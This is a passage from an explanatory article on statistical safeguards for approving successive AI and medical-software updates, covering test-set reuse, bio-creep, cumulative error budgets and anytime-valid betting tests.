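A developer who tests only one version at a time can still overuse a benchmark, because each result influences the next version. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with a simple prediction model. The starting model was already the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 observations at a nominal 10% level and learned only whether each had passed. After a pass, the developer changed the model further in the same direction.

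At least one inferior version passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the model's AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests, but had fallen by 0.025 on average. Pass/fail results alone are therefore enough to overfit a test set.

A valid correction has to cover every version the developer might have proposed. The second proposal has two possibilities, depending on the first result, the third has four, and so on, so 15 tests involve 32,767 possible comparisons. Dividing the error rate equally among them leaves little power. Feng and colleagues instead give larger shares to the comparisons a developer is more likely to reach, and they pass an approved version's share on to later tests. In a simulation with 15 tests of mostly beneficial updates, equal division approved two updates on average, and their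 best method approved 5.5. Both methods kept the error rate within the nominal 10% in the first simulation.

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, repeatedly revised an AI agent that decides from trial data whether two drug products are equivalent. The agent was supposed to wrongly claim equivalence at most 5% of the time. When a fixed set of simulated studies determined which revisions to accept, at least one accepted version exceeded 5% in four of 20 runs. In a second task, the analysis of product experiments, no accepted version exceeded 5% in any run.

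The harmful revisions in the first task caused errors in kinds of study that the fixed set lacked. New examples of the kinds already in the set would not have revealed these errors, so a developer also has to widen the range of prompts over time. Neither experiment used safety prompts. The damage on a safety benchmark would depend on how closely developers follow its scores when they train the next version.

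### Small losses that add up

Fresh prompts don't prevent a gradual decline if the developer always compares a new version with the previous one. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that compares text classifiers this way. It blocks a release if the pass rate on altered inputs falls by more than a set threshold, and each accepted version becomes the next baseline. The tool catches large drops, as in one test where retraining raised a model's accuracy from 46% to 73% but lowered its pass rate on inputs with extra spaces from 69% to 45%. But it would never block a series of drops that each stay within the threshold. The tool also reuses one set of test inputs for every version.

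If each of ten successive updates is worse by nearly the full 1-point non-inferiority margin, the failure rate rises by almost 10 points in total. A series can come closer to this worst case on a larger benchmark, because the test is more precise and updates just within the margin pass more often. For example, if the loss differential has a standard deviation of 0.3, an update that is 0.8 points worse passes only 13% of the time with 5,600 prompts, but 68% of the time with 100,000.

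Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Drug B may be non-inferior to drug A, and drug C may be non-inferior to drug B, even though C is clearly worse than A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in diagnostic software. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than 5 points.

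In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures switched roles with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the last version, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows average results over 50 runs. Specificity was always within half a point of sensitivity.

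| Version used for comparison | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no updates allowed) | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Original version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| All approved versions, with an error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

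In the first simulation, the software lost about 7 points when new versions were compared with the last version, even though there were no false approvals in the ordinary sense. Comparing with the original version prevented that loss. In the second simulation, however, the original was weak, so the software could lose much of its later improvement and still pass. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

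The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on plans that let manufacturers of medical AI make changes agreed in advance without a new application. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for lung disease, under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity and also be non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients. Reports from hospitals can't replace these checks because, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, gradual deterioration isn't a reportable event and so doesn't appear in the FDA's adverse-event database.

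An AI developer who wants a fixed reference has to keep the old model and run it again on each new set of prompts. The comparison usually needs more prompts as the reference gets older, because versions further apart disagree more often.

### An error budget for a series of updates

False approvals accumulate even when every version is compared with a fixed reference. If ten unacceptable versions each independently have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the tests of all future updates. If the tests' significance levels add up to 5%, the chance of ever approving an unacceptable version is at most 5%, provided each test remains valid however the developer chose the version.

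The significance levels can add up to 5% even if the series of updates never ends. Sun and colleagues give update r a share of 6/(π²r²), and these shares add up to 1 because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The next table uses these shares with a total of 5% and shows how many prompts are needed for 80% power when the margin is 1 point, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the two versions are equally safe.

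| Update | Level of the test | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single test, no budget | 5% | 5,600 |
| 1st | 3.0% | 6,600 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 16,400 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 25,900 |

The hundredth update needs only about four times as many prompts as the first, although its level is 10,000 times stricter.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on the two statistical tasks, with a fixed reference, newly simulated data for each update and a total error budget of 0.5%. No accepted version exceeded its permitted error rate in any run. The final versions had 82% and 96% of the power achieved with an ideal acceptance rule. But their validator can generate unlimited data with known answers, whereas a safety developer has to write new prompts and grade the responses.

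Feng and colleagues' simulations used an error budget that allows an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. The share of the budget used by a test becomes available again once the test is old enough. The main drawback was delay. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, specificity ended near 80% with or without the budget, but its average over the whole period was 75.3% with the budget and 77.0% when the software only had to be compared with its last version.

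This guarantee fails if the ranking of the versions changes over time. In a simulation where the ranking changed, the budget policy ended with a specificity of 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that control errors when the data change. AI developers face the same difficulty when new kinds of jailbreak appear, because these can change which of two versions is safer.

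### Looking before the test is finished

A developer who gets a p-value of 0.08 from 1,000 prompts may be tempted to run another 1,000 and test all 2,000. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the batches are equal and the nominal size is 5%, stopping at the first significant result gives an actual size of 8.3% with two tests and 14% with five. In Sun and colleagues' product experiments, one revision of the agent checked the data daily for two weeks, which raised the false rejection rate to 17%.

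An anytime-valid test keeps its size however often the developer checks the results. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, build one from a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, so wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% test, the developer can stop and reject the null hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 20.

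With pass/fail grading, the bets can be on the discordant items. Suppose the developer always bets 30% of current wealth that the next discordant item will go against the successor. Wealth is multiplied by 1.3 if it does and by 0.7 if it doesn't, which averages to 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. In the 1,000-prompt example, where 22 items went against the successor and 10 against the predecessor, the final wealth is

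1.3²² × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 9

This is not enough to reject, although the ordinary one-sided test had a p-value of 0.025. Even the best fixed bet in hindsight, 37.5%, would have produced a final wealth of only 10. But the developer can continue testing. If later items split in the same proportion, the 30% bet reaches the 20 needed to reject after about 44 discordant items in total, or nearly 1,400 prompts.

Zhou and colleagues use such bets to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by no more than a tolerance. As in prediction-powered inference, human labels correct an AI judge, but here people label selected prompts one at a time. The usual method selects mostly prompts on which the judge has low confidence. This can work badly with betting, because a high-confidence error on a prompt that was unlikely to be selected produces a very large correction. Wealth must never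 become negative, so every bet has to be small enough to allow for such a correction, even if none occurs.

Their method therefore sets a minimum labelling rate for each prompt, based on how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels than the other methods on two sets of accuracy data. The usual selection method needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The same problem is likely on safety benchmarks, where a grader is confident about most responses. The guarantee covers the average over a fixed pool of prompts, so a claim about new prompts would also need to allow for the choice of pool.

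*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to test whether the whole distribution of a behaviour score, such as a toxicity rating, differs between a baseline model and a changed model by more than a tolerance.

Anytime validity covers only repeated looks at one comparison, so a developer with many updates still needs an error budget. For the tenth update in the table above, wealth would have to reach about 3,300 instead of 20. Because wealth grows by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 2.7 times as many prompts.
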